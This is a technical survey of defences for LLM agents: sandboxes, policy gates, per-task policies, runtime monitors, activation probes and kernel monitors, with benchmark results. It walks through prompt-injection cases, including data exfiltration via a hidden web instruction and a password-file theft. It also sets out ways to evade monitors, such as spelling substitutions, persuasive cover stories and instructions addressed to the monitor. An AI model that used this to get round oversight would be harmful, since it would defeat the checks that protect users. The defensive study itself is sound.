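- It covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools or its add-on servers, which run directly on the host.
- If it cannot start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it.
- If a command fails inside it, the agent can ask to run the command again outside. In auto mode, the classifier decides.

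An administrator can turn the sandbox on for everyone, prevent Claude Code from starting without it, and block the agent from retrying commands outside it. Containing the file tools and add-on servers requires running the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine.

Anthropic leaves the sandbox off because Docker does not work inside it, most database clients cannot connect from it, and some common command-line tools fail in it on macOS. Users who constantly run into such failures may switch off the sandbox, much as they switched off the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that automatic approval inside a sandbox limits the danger only if somebody has configured the sandbox correctly.

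But reviewing a stranger's library requires much less access than everyday development, because the agent doesn't need to connect to the company's database or publish code. The engineer could copy the library into a fresh virtual machine, let the agent use keys only through a proxy, and delete the machine afterwards. The agent could then build the library and run its tests without asking for approval, and there would be little for a planted program to steal. According to OpenAI (2026), the company already requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox, and it blocks or reviews connections to unfamiliar sites.

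Like a split-model design, the sandbox would not make the agent's judgement more reliable. The agent could still tell the engineer that a malicious library is safe. The AI Now Institute also opposes letting agents that read untrusted data inform security decisions, but taken literally, this would rule out almost every assistant and agent in a SOC. A narrower rule, as with phishing reports, would be to investigate the problems an agent reports but never adopt a library just because the agent found none.

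## A policy gate between an agent and the operating system

A policy gate uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement, which Claude Code's classifier and Codex's automatic reviewer rely on. For *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, the independent researcher Jing (2026) built such a gate for agents on a Windows computer and measured how much it stopped. Jing assumes that an attacker controls everything the agent writes and is trying to get past the gate. The attacker cannot change the gate, its rules or its records, because they are all outside the folders the agent can write to.

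### One deletion, four roles

In accounting, separation of duties means that whoever proposes a payment cannot also approve it. Jing's design applies this to an agent by dividing the work among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. Suppose an agent has finished examining a suspicious installer and wants to delete its copy. An invented record of the request might look like this:

```
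operation: delete_file
path:      D:\cases\4182\installer.exe
script:    D:\staging\delete-4182.ps1
```

1. The planner writes a short script that deletes the file and submits the record.
2. The policy gate compares the record with its 17 rules and answers "allow", "ask" or "deny". Suppose the rules require a person's approval for deletions. The gate notes exactly what the script contains and asks an administrator. If nobody answers in time, the request counts as rejected.
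3. The administrator approves. The executor checks that the script has not changed and that nobody has used the approval before, then runs the script.
4. The system writes the decision, the execution and the outcome to a ledger, a file to which it only adds lines. The auditor reviews the ledger on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, such as an approved action with no recorded outcome.

The whole system is 1,635 lines of Python, so one person could realistically review it.

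### Typed records and approvals that work once

The command filters in the GuardFall survey failed because a shell rewrites a command after the filter has checked it. A typed record contains no shell text for the gate to interpret. It contains an operation from a fixed list and a full path, whereas a Windows command can refer to the same file by a shortened name, a relative path or a variable. The full path can still be ambiguous, because a folder in it may be a link to another location.

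The record describes the action, but the computer runs the script. Jing therefore ties each approval to a digest of the script, a short code computed from its contents. Changing even one byte gives a different digest. The executor runs the script only if

digest of the script now = digest in the approval, and the approval is unused.

This shows only that the script has not changed since the gate examined it, so somebody still has to check that the script matches its description in the record before approving it.

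A change between the check and the action is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines these flaws in agents. In one of its countermeasures, a model rewrites the user's request so that the agent checks again just before acting. Jing's executor does the second check in code, regardless of the agent's instructions.

Other designs use much the same idea. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gate that converts each action to a standard form, checks that someone has authorised its exact effect, and marks the permission as used in a ledger. Microsoft's open-source governance toolkit accepted an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol" in September 2026, according to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026). A fail-closed protocol refuses the action if an error occurs.

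### 313 cases and eight versions

Jing's benchmark has five groups of cases:

- 54 normal operations;
- 74 openly dangerous ones, such as deleting protected files or editing the Windows registry;
- 122 disguised attacks, which use 15 families of tricks to hide a forbidden command;
- 31 attempts to change a script after approval, or to forge or reuse an approval;
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file or a ledger that the system cannot write to.

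The eight versions run from B0, which has no gate, to B7, the deployed system. Jing's main comparison leaves out B1, a control kept from an earlier stage, and B3, both of which accept only text commands.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Openly dangerous operations allowed | Normal operations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0: no gate | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| B2: gate that reads command text | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
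| B4: typed records only | 22.2% (of 18 attacks) | not reported | 0% |
| B5: all four roles | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| B6: B5 plus a digest check before execution | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| B7: B6 plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The attack rates exclude five disguised commands that Windows would never have run, which leaves 117. Without a gate, 115 of these succeeded. The gate that reads command text stopped 64, the rest of the four-role design stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 more, leaving nine. The sandbox accounts for about a quarter of the total reduction, but it stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past everything else. Jing warns against crediting the architecture with the sandbox's effect.

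Against the 31 attacks on approvals, the digest check raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference against disguised attacks, which it was not designed to stop.

The test of typed records, one of the two central ideas, was small because only 18 of the disguised attacks could take that form. Four succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 45%.

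The headline figure of 7.7% also excludes the openly dangerous operations, of which the deployed system allowed 23% (17 of 74). Some of those 17 may have only triggered a request for approval, because Jing counts every "ask" as approved, reasoning that an agent working alone might approve its own request. This makes the attack figures pessimistic, but it also makes the false denial rate look better than it should. A gate that asked permission for every normal task would have a false denial rate of zero, even though it would wear out the person answering.

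The 11.1% false denial rate is six of 54 normal operations, with a plausible range of 5% to 22%. The rate was 20.4% before Jing found that five of the original 11 denials were read-only operations that the test had wrongly treated as writes. The gate itself denied none of the 54. Jing traces the remaining six denials to mismatched permissions. The gate allows work in both the temporary folder and the workspace, while the sandbox allows changes only in the current working folder. Aligning these permissions should recover some of the lost usefulness without weakening any rule.

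### When the commands really ran

The B7 figures come from a simulation that predicts what the sandbox would block. To check them, Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox, on a copy of the deployed system, and 66 gave a usable result. The sandbox blocked 61 of those 66, and the other five (7.6%) had an effect.

The close match with the simulated 7.7% is a coincidence. The simulation had also predicted that five of the 94 commands would have an effect, but none of them were the five that had an effect on the real system. On the 66 usable cases, it predicted a rate of only 3.0%. The simulation and the real system agreed on 89.4% of the 94 commands, mostly because those commands had no effect in either.

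Three of the five successful commands deleted files inside the workspace, where the sandbox allows changes. The fourth result was unreliable because of files the agent had created for itself. The fifth command deleted a decoy file outside the workspace, on a different drive, without warning. The sandbox blocks writing anywhere outside the workspace but blocks deletion only on the workspace's drive. If the agent in the example worked on drive D, this sandbox would not stop it from deleting files on drive C.

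Jing also ran the commands with the sandbox switched off. In 88 valid pairs of runs, 45 commands (51.1%) went from blocked to executed, and none went the other way. This is better evidence of the sandbox's value than the simulation, since the commands really ran. Such tests need care, because two commands in the first attempt reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

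The attack rate may still be too low. Jing wrote both the system and the benchmark and ran everything on one computer. Jing froze the cases before testing any version, so they could not be tailored to the gate, but then changed the gate in response to them. The main results come from the gate's fourth version and the seventh revision of its rules. Nobody rewrote the attacks after studying those rules, as a real attacker could, so the results provide little evidence of how the gate would perform against an adaptive attack.

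### Telling the model to ask first

Instructing the model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous was not a reliable alternative to a gate in Jing's tests. Jing gave that instruction to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and asked each to decide on 150 of the cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised attacks. Repeated answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise random variation.

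The counting rule is strict because here too it treats a request for approval as permission, although the prompt told the models to ask. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on both the dangerous and the disguised cases, but about a third of its answers across the whole test were requests for approval. It would still have done badly if those requests had not counted as permission. Normal operations made up a fifth of the cases, so even if it approved all of those, it must have given outright permission in at least 59% of the remaining cases. It often treated the words "please execute this" as sufficient authorisation.

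Jing's comparison covers an instruction given to a model, but a separate model used only as a judge may do better. Ge (2026) reports that such judges intercepted between 93.0% and 98.5% of malicious tool calls in two classes of test. The two papers' benchmarks differ too much for a direct comparison. Jing also thinks a model could help with questions that depend on context, provided that the final decision follows fixed rules, but has not tested this combination. The gate has no model costs, whereas the three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

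### Four defects that design reviews missed

The benchmark uncovered four defects in Jing's own system.

One was a programming error that made the gate fail on two kinds of typed record. The gate treated the failure as a denial, so the system appeared stricter when part of it didn't work. A test that counted only blocked attacks would have given the broken gate a higher score.

Another defect in an early version let an agent get a harmless script approved and then replace it, because that version checked the digest of the typed record but not that of the script. Two of seven variants of this attack deleted a decoy file. None of the seven ran after Jing added a check of the script's digest.

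The system also let agents reuse some approvals, blocking only 77.8% of attempts. The recorded verdicts looked normal, and Jing found the problem only by running a used approval again. The executor now records each use itself, and an approval still counts as used if a later step fails.

The fourth defect was that the ledger lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. It lost 9.66% of records with two processes, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, and 12 lines were garbled. The program that read the ledger skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so an auditor would have had no reason to suspect a gap. An attacker who got an agent to take many actions in parallel could have hidden some of them without tampering with the ledger directly.

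Jing fixed this by making each process lock the file, write its record in one operation and wait until the disk has stored it. No records went missing in further tests with up to eight writers, though each write took about 4.5 times as long. The ledger now also needs a separate check that counts damaged lines.

A long ledger can also slow the gate, because the system has to look up earlier approvals. With 50,000 lines, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds until Jing cut this to under one millisecond by starting the search from the end of the file. Finding the oldest record still takes 228 milliseconds, which an attacker could exploit by repeatedly asking for old approvals. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would fill 50,000 lines within a month or two.

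### One decision, two approvals

Even a single-use approval can result in an action running twice. Suppose an administrator lets an agent delete the oldest backup. The deletion succeeds, but a network fault blocks the reply, so the agent asks again. If the gate issues a fresh approval based on the administrator's earlier decision, the agent deletes the next-oldest backup too.

In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested three families of models with 282 high-risk actions whose outcomes they deliberately left uncertain. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs, and in 58% of the runs where the acknowledgement went missing. Agents in ordinary use would do this less often, since most actions return a clear result.

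Xu and colleagues propose attaching the limit to the person's decision. Their ledger stores the action in a standard form, the decision that authorised it, and a budget b, the number of times it may happen. If the agent asks again, the ledger returns the existing record instead of a new approval. This gives a chain of limits:

effects ≤ executions allowed ≤ approvals issued ≤ b.

The last step, ensuring that an allowed execution takes effect only once, depends on the system that carries out the action. Each retry carries the same key, and the system must recognise it and return the earlier result instead of repeating the action. If the system ignores keys, a crash at the wrong moment can still cause a second deletion.

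Jing tested cases where an agent reuses an old approval, but not cases where it receives a new approval based on an old decision. Asking the administrator each time would avoid this problem only if the administrator knew that the first deletion had succeeded.

### Progent: a policy for each task

Jing's rules are the same for every task, so they have to allow anything a legitimate task might need. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), which held up fairly well against AutoDojo's adaptive attacks, uses a narrower policy for each task. It places the gate between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values passed to it. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it, and the gate blocks any call that no rule covers.

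A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. To check this, an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If it finds one, the change needs approval.

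In the earlier phishing example, the first policy might allow the agent to read the delivery record and quarantine any one mailbox. Once the record shows who received the email, the model can narrow the quarantine rule to that address without approval. If the email then tricks the model into adding the finance director's address, the solver finds that the change would allow a new call, and Progent asks for approval.

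Without much loss of task completion, Progent cut the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These figures assume a careless user who accepts every proposed expansion of the policy. With a careful reviewer, the AgentDojo rate fell to zero, and only 6% of policy changes needed review. Keeping the first policy unchanged reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

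Like Costa and colleagues, Shi and colleagues left AgentDojo's hotel-recommendation attacks out of their results. They acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls or changes only what the agent writes.

The policy also has to describe actions precisely. A rule about a mailbox address is easy to check, but if the only tool is a general command line, the rule has to match command text and has the same weaknesses as a command filter. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assessed an earlier version of Progent, notes that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand and that a hostile tool result might loosen the policy. The solver now detects such loosening, but someone still has to reject the change.

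Xu and colleagues also tested Progent on 282 workflows. Progent allowed 11% of unauthorised first actions and 17% of actions whose details had changed after approval. It allowed every repeated action, because its rules do not count how many times a call has been made.

### AARM: judging an action by what came before

An agent with permission to read customer records and send email can leak the records by doing one after the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that approving actions one at a time cannot detect such leaks, and that a reviewer can find them in a complete log only by piecing the sequence together. Jing's gate has this limitation because it checks each action separately. Progent can change its rules during a task, but only if the model detects the need.

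Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, published a specification in February for gates that take the sequence into account. An AARM system updates its record of the session after each action:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}.

Here Cₙ is everything recorded up to step n, aₙ is the latest action, oₙ is its output, and δₙ is what the system infers from them, such as whether the agent has read personal data. A rule can then allow email in general but block messages to outsiders once the system infers that the agent has read such data.

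Errico sorts actions into four categories. The first covers actions that are always forbidden, such as deleting the production database. The second covers actions that are normally allowed but become suspicious in context, and the third covers those that are normally denied but match what the user asked for. The fourth covers actions the system cannot yet judge. The gate can allow an action, deny it, change its details, refer it to a person or defer it until more information arrives. By default, the gate denies a deferred action if nothing resolves it in time.

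AARM also recommends, but does not require, measuring how far an agent has drifted from the original request r₀:

d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cos(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ)).

The function "embed" uses a trained model to turn text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction, so a larger d means more drift. This measure might suit an agent that writes sales reports, but an investigation that starts with a phishing email and ends with login records from another country would score as drift even though the agent is doing its job. The measure also puts a trained model back into the gate, which attackers can try to fool. Errico leaves open whether some attacks will always look the same as legitimate work.

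AARM requires a signed receipt for every action, so that anyone can detect later changes to it. But a signature cannot reveal that the system never stored a receipt. If Jing's ledger had signed its records, those that survived the simultaneous writes would all have passed the check. Errico recommends, but does not require, linking each entry in the session record to the one before, which exposes some gaps.

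The specification describes four places to put the gate: in front of the agent's tools, inside the agent's own software, in the operating system's kernel, or inside a vendor's service. A gate in the kernel is the hardest to bypass, but it handles operations such as opening a file or a connection and has no record of what the user asked for. Errico therefore says a kernel gate alone cannot meet the specification. A gate inside the agent's software has the most context, but a badly connected tool can bypass it.

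AARM contains no measurements. Vanta, a compliance software company, gave it to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in April (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*). The alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* is still working on AARM's conformance requirements and benchmarks, but Airia (2026), which sells a gateway for AI agents, announced in August that its product conformed. Microsoft has a comparable specification with eight points at which software can check an agent. Its governance toolkit also enforces fixed policies at the point of action (Microsoft, 2026).

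A buyer can learn from a conformance claim which functions a product has, but not what share of attacks it stops. For instance, AARM forbids any mode in which a failure lets actions bypass the policy. Jing was designed to meet the same requirement, but it failed closed in only 87.5% of cases when the benchmark deliberately broke parts of the system.

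## Monitors that watch a running agent for manipulation

A policy gate allows any action its rules permit, even if text written by an attacker led the agent to request it. A runtime monitor looks for signs of that influence. It may examine the text the agent reads, the agent's reasoning, the model's internal activity, or what the agent's commands do to the computer.

In April 2025, Meta released LlamaFirewall, an open-source monitor that combines several such checks. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) call it a "final layer of defense" and say that Meta uses it in production.

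### LlamaFirewall's three scanners

Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of an agent that plans a holiday. An attacker has hidden an instruction on a travel site for the agent to send the user's chat history to an outside server.

1. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier with 86 million parameters, scans the page before the agent reads it. If it finds wording typical of an injection, LlamaFirewall drops the page.
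2. If PromptGuard 2 misses the note, AlignmentCheck may catch its effect. This scanner uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. Summarising old chats has nothing to do with planning a holiday, so LlamaFirewall stops the agent before it sends anything.
3. CodeShield examines any code the agent writes. It uses fixed rules to find insecure patterns in eight programming languages, and LlamaFirewall rejects the code until the agent fixes it.

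CodeShield can also find a fault that nobody planted, such as an insecure database query that the agent copied from a popular post.

PromptGuard 2 can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. This increases false alarms on long documents. If each segment has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless log extract of 20 segments has an 18% chance of triggering at least one.

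AlignmentCheck considers everything the agent has done so far, which helps it catch injections that look harmless in isolation, according to Meta's *AlignmentCheck*. It works less well when the agent's model does not show its reasoning. It can also miss manipulation in a SOC when the resulting action fits the user's goal. For example, if an analyst asks an agent to triage an alert, a cover story in the log could persuade the agent to close it. AlignmentCheck is unlikely to flag this because closing alerts is part of triage.

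### What the scanners achieved

Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, using agents built on ten models. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time with no defence, 7.5% with PromptGuard 2 alone, 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone and 1.75% with the full system.

Task completion fell from 47.7% to 42.7%, so the agents completed about 10% fewer tasks. PromptGuard 2 alone reduced completion only slightly, which suggests that AlignmentCheck caused most of the drop. CodeShield can hardly have affected either figure, because office tasks involve little code. In a separate test on code samples, 96% of CodeShield's alarms were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure samples.

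The two text scanners complement each other fairly well. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, PromptGuard 2 let through 43% and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their mistakes were independent, about 1.2% of all attempted attacks would succeed with both scanners running. The actual figure was 1.75%, so attacks that get past one scanner are somewhat more likely to get past the other.

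PromptGuard 2 did much better on Meta's own dataset, detecting 97.5% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cybersecurity for Agents*. AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset with a false positive rate of 2.5%. PromptGuard 2's two results probably differ because the tests used different kinds of attack, and Meta designed it to recognise the wording of general-purpose jailbreaks.

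Tests by other researchers in 2026 suggest that PromptGuard 2's protection varies widely by setting. *ActGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports results on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. PromptGuard 2 lowered the attack success rate from 51% to 36% overall, but only from 80% to 79.5% on everyday tasks. Task completion barely changed when there was no attack, but fell from 35% to 20% under attack, probably because the scanner withheld information the agent needed along with the injection.

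In *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), four of six attacks on a banking agent succeeded with or without the PromptGuard scanner. The test was very small and did not use AlignmentCheck, so it is weak evidence about LlamaFirewall as a whole.

Other filters stop more attacks but interfere more with ordinary work. In the *ActGuard* comparison, 1.4% of attacks got past Protect AI's detector, but the agent completed only 1.7% of its tasks even without an attack. *AutoDojo* reports the same completion rate. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates AgentDojo's published results and finds that an injection classifier lowered attack success to 7.9%, but also lowered task completion from 67.1% to 42.1%.

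A better model can reduce the number of harmless tasks that an agent fails to complete because of a guard. *CT0* (2026) compares two ways of using a cybersecurity model as a guard, called System 1 and System 2. With no guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. With the System 1 guard, four attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With the System 2 guard, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks.

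Meta's baseline of 17.6% is also out of date. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 AgentDojo cases each, using the benchmark's standard attack, and none of the attacks succeeded even without a defence. On such a test, a monitor can only lower performance. Adaptive attacks still succeed against current models, and earlier ones beat several classifiers similar to PromptGuard.

### Ten injections in a million log entries

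A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but a SOC's agent reads a great deal of harmless text. Suppose it reads one million log entries in a day, and ten of them contain injections. A detector with 95% recall, meaning that it catches 95% of injections, will catch 9.5 of the ten on average. If its false positive rate is 1%, it will also flag about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless entries. The share of alarms that are real is

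(0.95 × 10) / (0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) ≈ 0.00095, or 0.095%.

The table compares this with a detector whose false positive rate is a hundred times lower. The last row assumes an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm.

| | 1% false positive rate | 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.095% | 8.7% |
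| Analysts' time per day | 834 hours | 9 hours |

With the first detector, an analyst would check about 1,050 alarms for each real one. Improving its recall would hardly help, since even if it caught all ten injections, only 0.1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001%.

False alarm rates this low are hard to verify. By the rule of three, a tester would need to run the detector on 30,000 harmless entries with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. Those entries should come from the SOC's own logs, because text that is rare in a benchmark may be common there.

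One way to reduce the load is to have a fast detector send its alarms to a slower, more accurate one. A language model takes about a second to check one item, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026). At that rate, checking a million entries one after another would take 11.6 days, while checking the first detector's 10,000 alarms would take less than three hours. If the second detector also had 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about nine real alarms and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, harmless text that looks like an injection may well set off both detectors.

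### Changes inside the model

PromptGuard 2 detects injections by their wording, but some monitors measure how the agent's own model reacts to them. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) found in *Get my drift?* that these numbers shift in a recognisable way when a model picks up a new task from a document.

Their system, TaskTracker, runs the model on the user's request alone and then on the request together with the document. It records the activations of the last token each time. If hₗ stands for those activations at layer l, the change is

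Δₗ = hₗ(request and document) − hₗ(request).

A simple classifier then uses Δ to decide whether the document contains an injected task. If an analyst asks for a count of failed logins, an ordinary log should barely change the model's task, but a username in the log that contains an instruction should change it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the classifier on harmless extra instructions, such as trivia questions placed in encyclopedia passages, then tested it on jailbreaks and malicious requests, neither of which was in the training data. Its ROC AUC was above 0.99 on all six models, meaning that it had a more than 99% chance of scoring a randomly chosen document with an injection higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Directly phrased questions also triggered the classifier more than the same questions occurring naturally in text, which suggests that it detects what the model treats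 as an instruction.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms. Suppose the scores of clean and injected documents follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUC is 0.99. A threshold that flags 1% of clean documents would catch 83% of injections. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the share caught to 33%. Real scores may follow other curves, but the AUC alone is not enough to judge whether a detector would suit a SOC.

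Later researchers found that such detectors, known as probes, can score well for the wrong reasons. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, warned that a near-perfect score does not prove that a probe detects malicious content. Kale and Vishwanath then examined probes that classify activations at a single moment, rather than comparing before and after as TaskTracker does. A program given only the length of the texts and the position in the conversation reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer, so a probe can learn those patterns and make little use of the text's meaning.

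To correct this, Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example to the training data. One was the same moment in the same task without the injection, and the other was a harmless notice formatted like an attack. The table shows the median rate at which the probes raised an alarm across six open models. "Familiar" applications are those that appeared in the training data.

| Text the agent has just read | Familiar, usual training | Familiar, added examples | New, usual training | New, added examples |
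|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text without the injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The added examples removed most false alarms, but in new applications the probe also missed many more plain-text attacks. A different threshold would catch some of these but cause more false alarms. Even the improved false-alarm rates are far too high for a probe to alert analysts directly, so a probe makes more sense as a first stage before a slower check. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic uses injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, and probes for other risks have cut the cost of checking by more than a factor of ten.

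Probes need access to a model's activations, which vendors of closed models rarely give their customers. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a workaround in which a small open model reads a copy of what the agent has read, and a probe examines the small model's activations. In tests on agents running other open models, this worked about as well as probing each agent's own model.

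A probe detects that a model has read something like an instruction, but not whether the model will obey it. It may also miss false statements that contain no instruction, since Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection only if it asks the agent to do something. They did not test attackers who know about the probe and write text to keep the activations looking normal.

### What the agent does to the computer

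A monitor in the operating system's kernel can record when an agent's commands open a file, start a program or contact a server, regardless of how an attacker worded a prompt injection. It is hard to tell which of these events are suspicious, because a coding agent may legitimately do all three.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both the messages between an agent and its model and the programs, files and connections that follow. It links the two by tracing which process started which, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's answer, and matching file names or addresses in the answer with those in the events. A second language model then reviews the combined record.

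In one test, an agent had to build a program, and its instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt injection. The agent read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the reviewing model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. Monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%. But the test covered only one attack and did not measure false alarms, and AgentSight only reports what happened.

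Argus can also stop an attack. In an example from *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project folder, and an attacker injects an instruction to read a cloud password file and upload it.

1. Argus uses a language model to derive a list of permissions from the user's request alone. The agent may change files in the project folder, and the company's policy also lets it download packages from one public site.
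2. Ordinary operations, such as reading source code or writing inside the folder, go ahead at once.
3. When a command opens the password file, Argus marks that process as having touched sensitive data. The mark spreads to any other process that receives data from it.
4. A second command tries to connect to the attacker's server. Argus holds the connection before any data leaves, finds that the user never mentioned the server, and ends that command.

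Tracking data between processes matters because an attacker can split a theft into steps that each look normal. A marked process cannot automatically send data, even to the approved download site.

Kashyap and colleagues built a benchmark of 126 attack runs, covering nine types of attack, and 43 harmless runs. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1, ran real commands in these tests. Argus stopped 61.1% to 100% of attacks depending on the model, with an average of 74.1%, and the agents kept 96.8% to 98.4% of their task performance. Argus still missed about a quarter of attacks on average, which is a lot, but defences of this kind usually reduce task performance more.

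Argus cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted operations. If the user asks for an incident report and an injection makes the agent write a false one, the kernel records an ordinary change to the right file. Cloud services pose a similar problem, because an agent opens the same kind of connection to Microsoft's servers whether it quarantines the right mailbox or the wrong one. These monitors also depend on a kernel that has not been compromised. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which describes a similar system for tracking files and processes, assumes that the attacker has not gained control of the kernel.

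Deployment data suggest that false alarms will be common. In The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), a security vendor describes 16.9 million SOC alerts, of which about 73,000 involved AI tools. It classified 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. Coding agents open shells, read stored passwords and create network tunnels as part of normal work, all of which can look like an intrusion. AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June. The vendor classified the alerts itself and benefits from demand for alert handling, but the figures are consistent with the base-rate calculation.

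### When the monitor reads the attacker's text

A monitor built on a language model has the same weakness as the agent it protects, because it also processes instructions and data as one sequence. An attacker can write instructions to the monitor directly or give the agent a convincing reason for a harmful action. In the second case, the agent repeats that reason in its own words, and a monitor such as AlignmentCheck may accept it.

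*When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested filters based on Meta's Llama Guard against malicious requests that looked like a tool's normal requirements. With the filters, the attack success rate fell by only 15.3% on GPT-4o and rose on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Small classifiers can be evaded by altering the spelling. Kashyap and colleagues cite tests in which replacing letters with similar-looking digits got injections past commercial filters up to 100% of the time, although the target model could still read them.

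One response is to restrict what the monitor reads. Argus uses a language model to judge an operation only if its fixed rules cannot settle the case. The model receives the user's request and a structured record of the operation, including the file or server involved, the chain of processes and any sensitive files they opened, but not the web page or the agent's conversation. Claude Code's approval classifier restricts its input in a similar way.

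File names and command arguments can still contain the attacker's words, so Argus instructs its model to treat any instruction in the record as evidence of an injection. To approve an operation, the model must also state a confidence of at least 0.7. Stated confidence is a weak safeguard, since Canale's alert-closing model always gave 0.9. Argus also reuses the model's verdicts within a session, so a mistaken approval can let the same operation through again.

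Restricting a monitor's input limits what it can check. A monitor that never reads the phishing email cannot determine whether the email justified quarantining a mailbox. It can only check whether the user asked for that kind of action.

An organisation can also use a different model for the monitor, preferably from another company, so that text tuned to fool the agent is less likely to also fool the monitor. This offers limited protection, since the attack in Friendly Fire worked unchanged on models from two companies. The monitor also needs to be capable enough for the task, which makes it expensive to run on every action.

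Attackers cannot sway fixed rules with persuasive text. Argus applies such rules to every operation before its other checks, and CodeShield uses only fixed rules. But rules that match text can be crude. In the *CT0* tests, a guard based on text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 tasks under attack, down from 42. Rules work better on facts the attacker cannot reword, such as which server a process is contacting.

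### What should follow an alarm

LlamaFirewall drops suspicious web pages. That suits an agent that plans holidays, but in a SOC the suspicious text may be the only record of a break-in. An attacker could add an obvious injection to a malicious request so that the filter hides the log entry from the agent. A SOC should therefore keep the original log entry, withhold the attacker-controlled field from the agent and send the entry to an analyst.

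When the alarm concerns an action, the system can block that action and let the agent continue. Argus ends the offending command and any processes it started, and the agent receives an error and can try another approach. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the whole session. If a decision takes too long, Argus ends the command instead of letting it run. An attacker could trigger all ten interventions to stop an investigation, and Kashyap and colleagues do not claim that Argus prevents this.

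If a password or key has already left the machine, the SOC has to revoke it and check what the attacker did with it, even if the monitor blocks the agent's next action. Revoking a key is easier if each agent session has its own short-lived one, because revoking a key that other services share can cause an outage.

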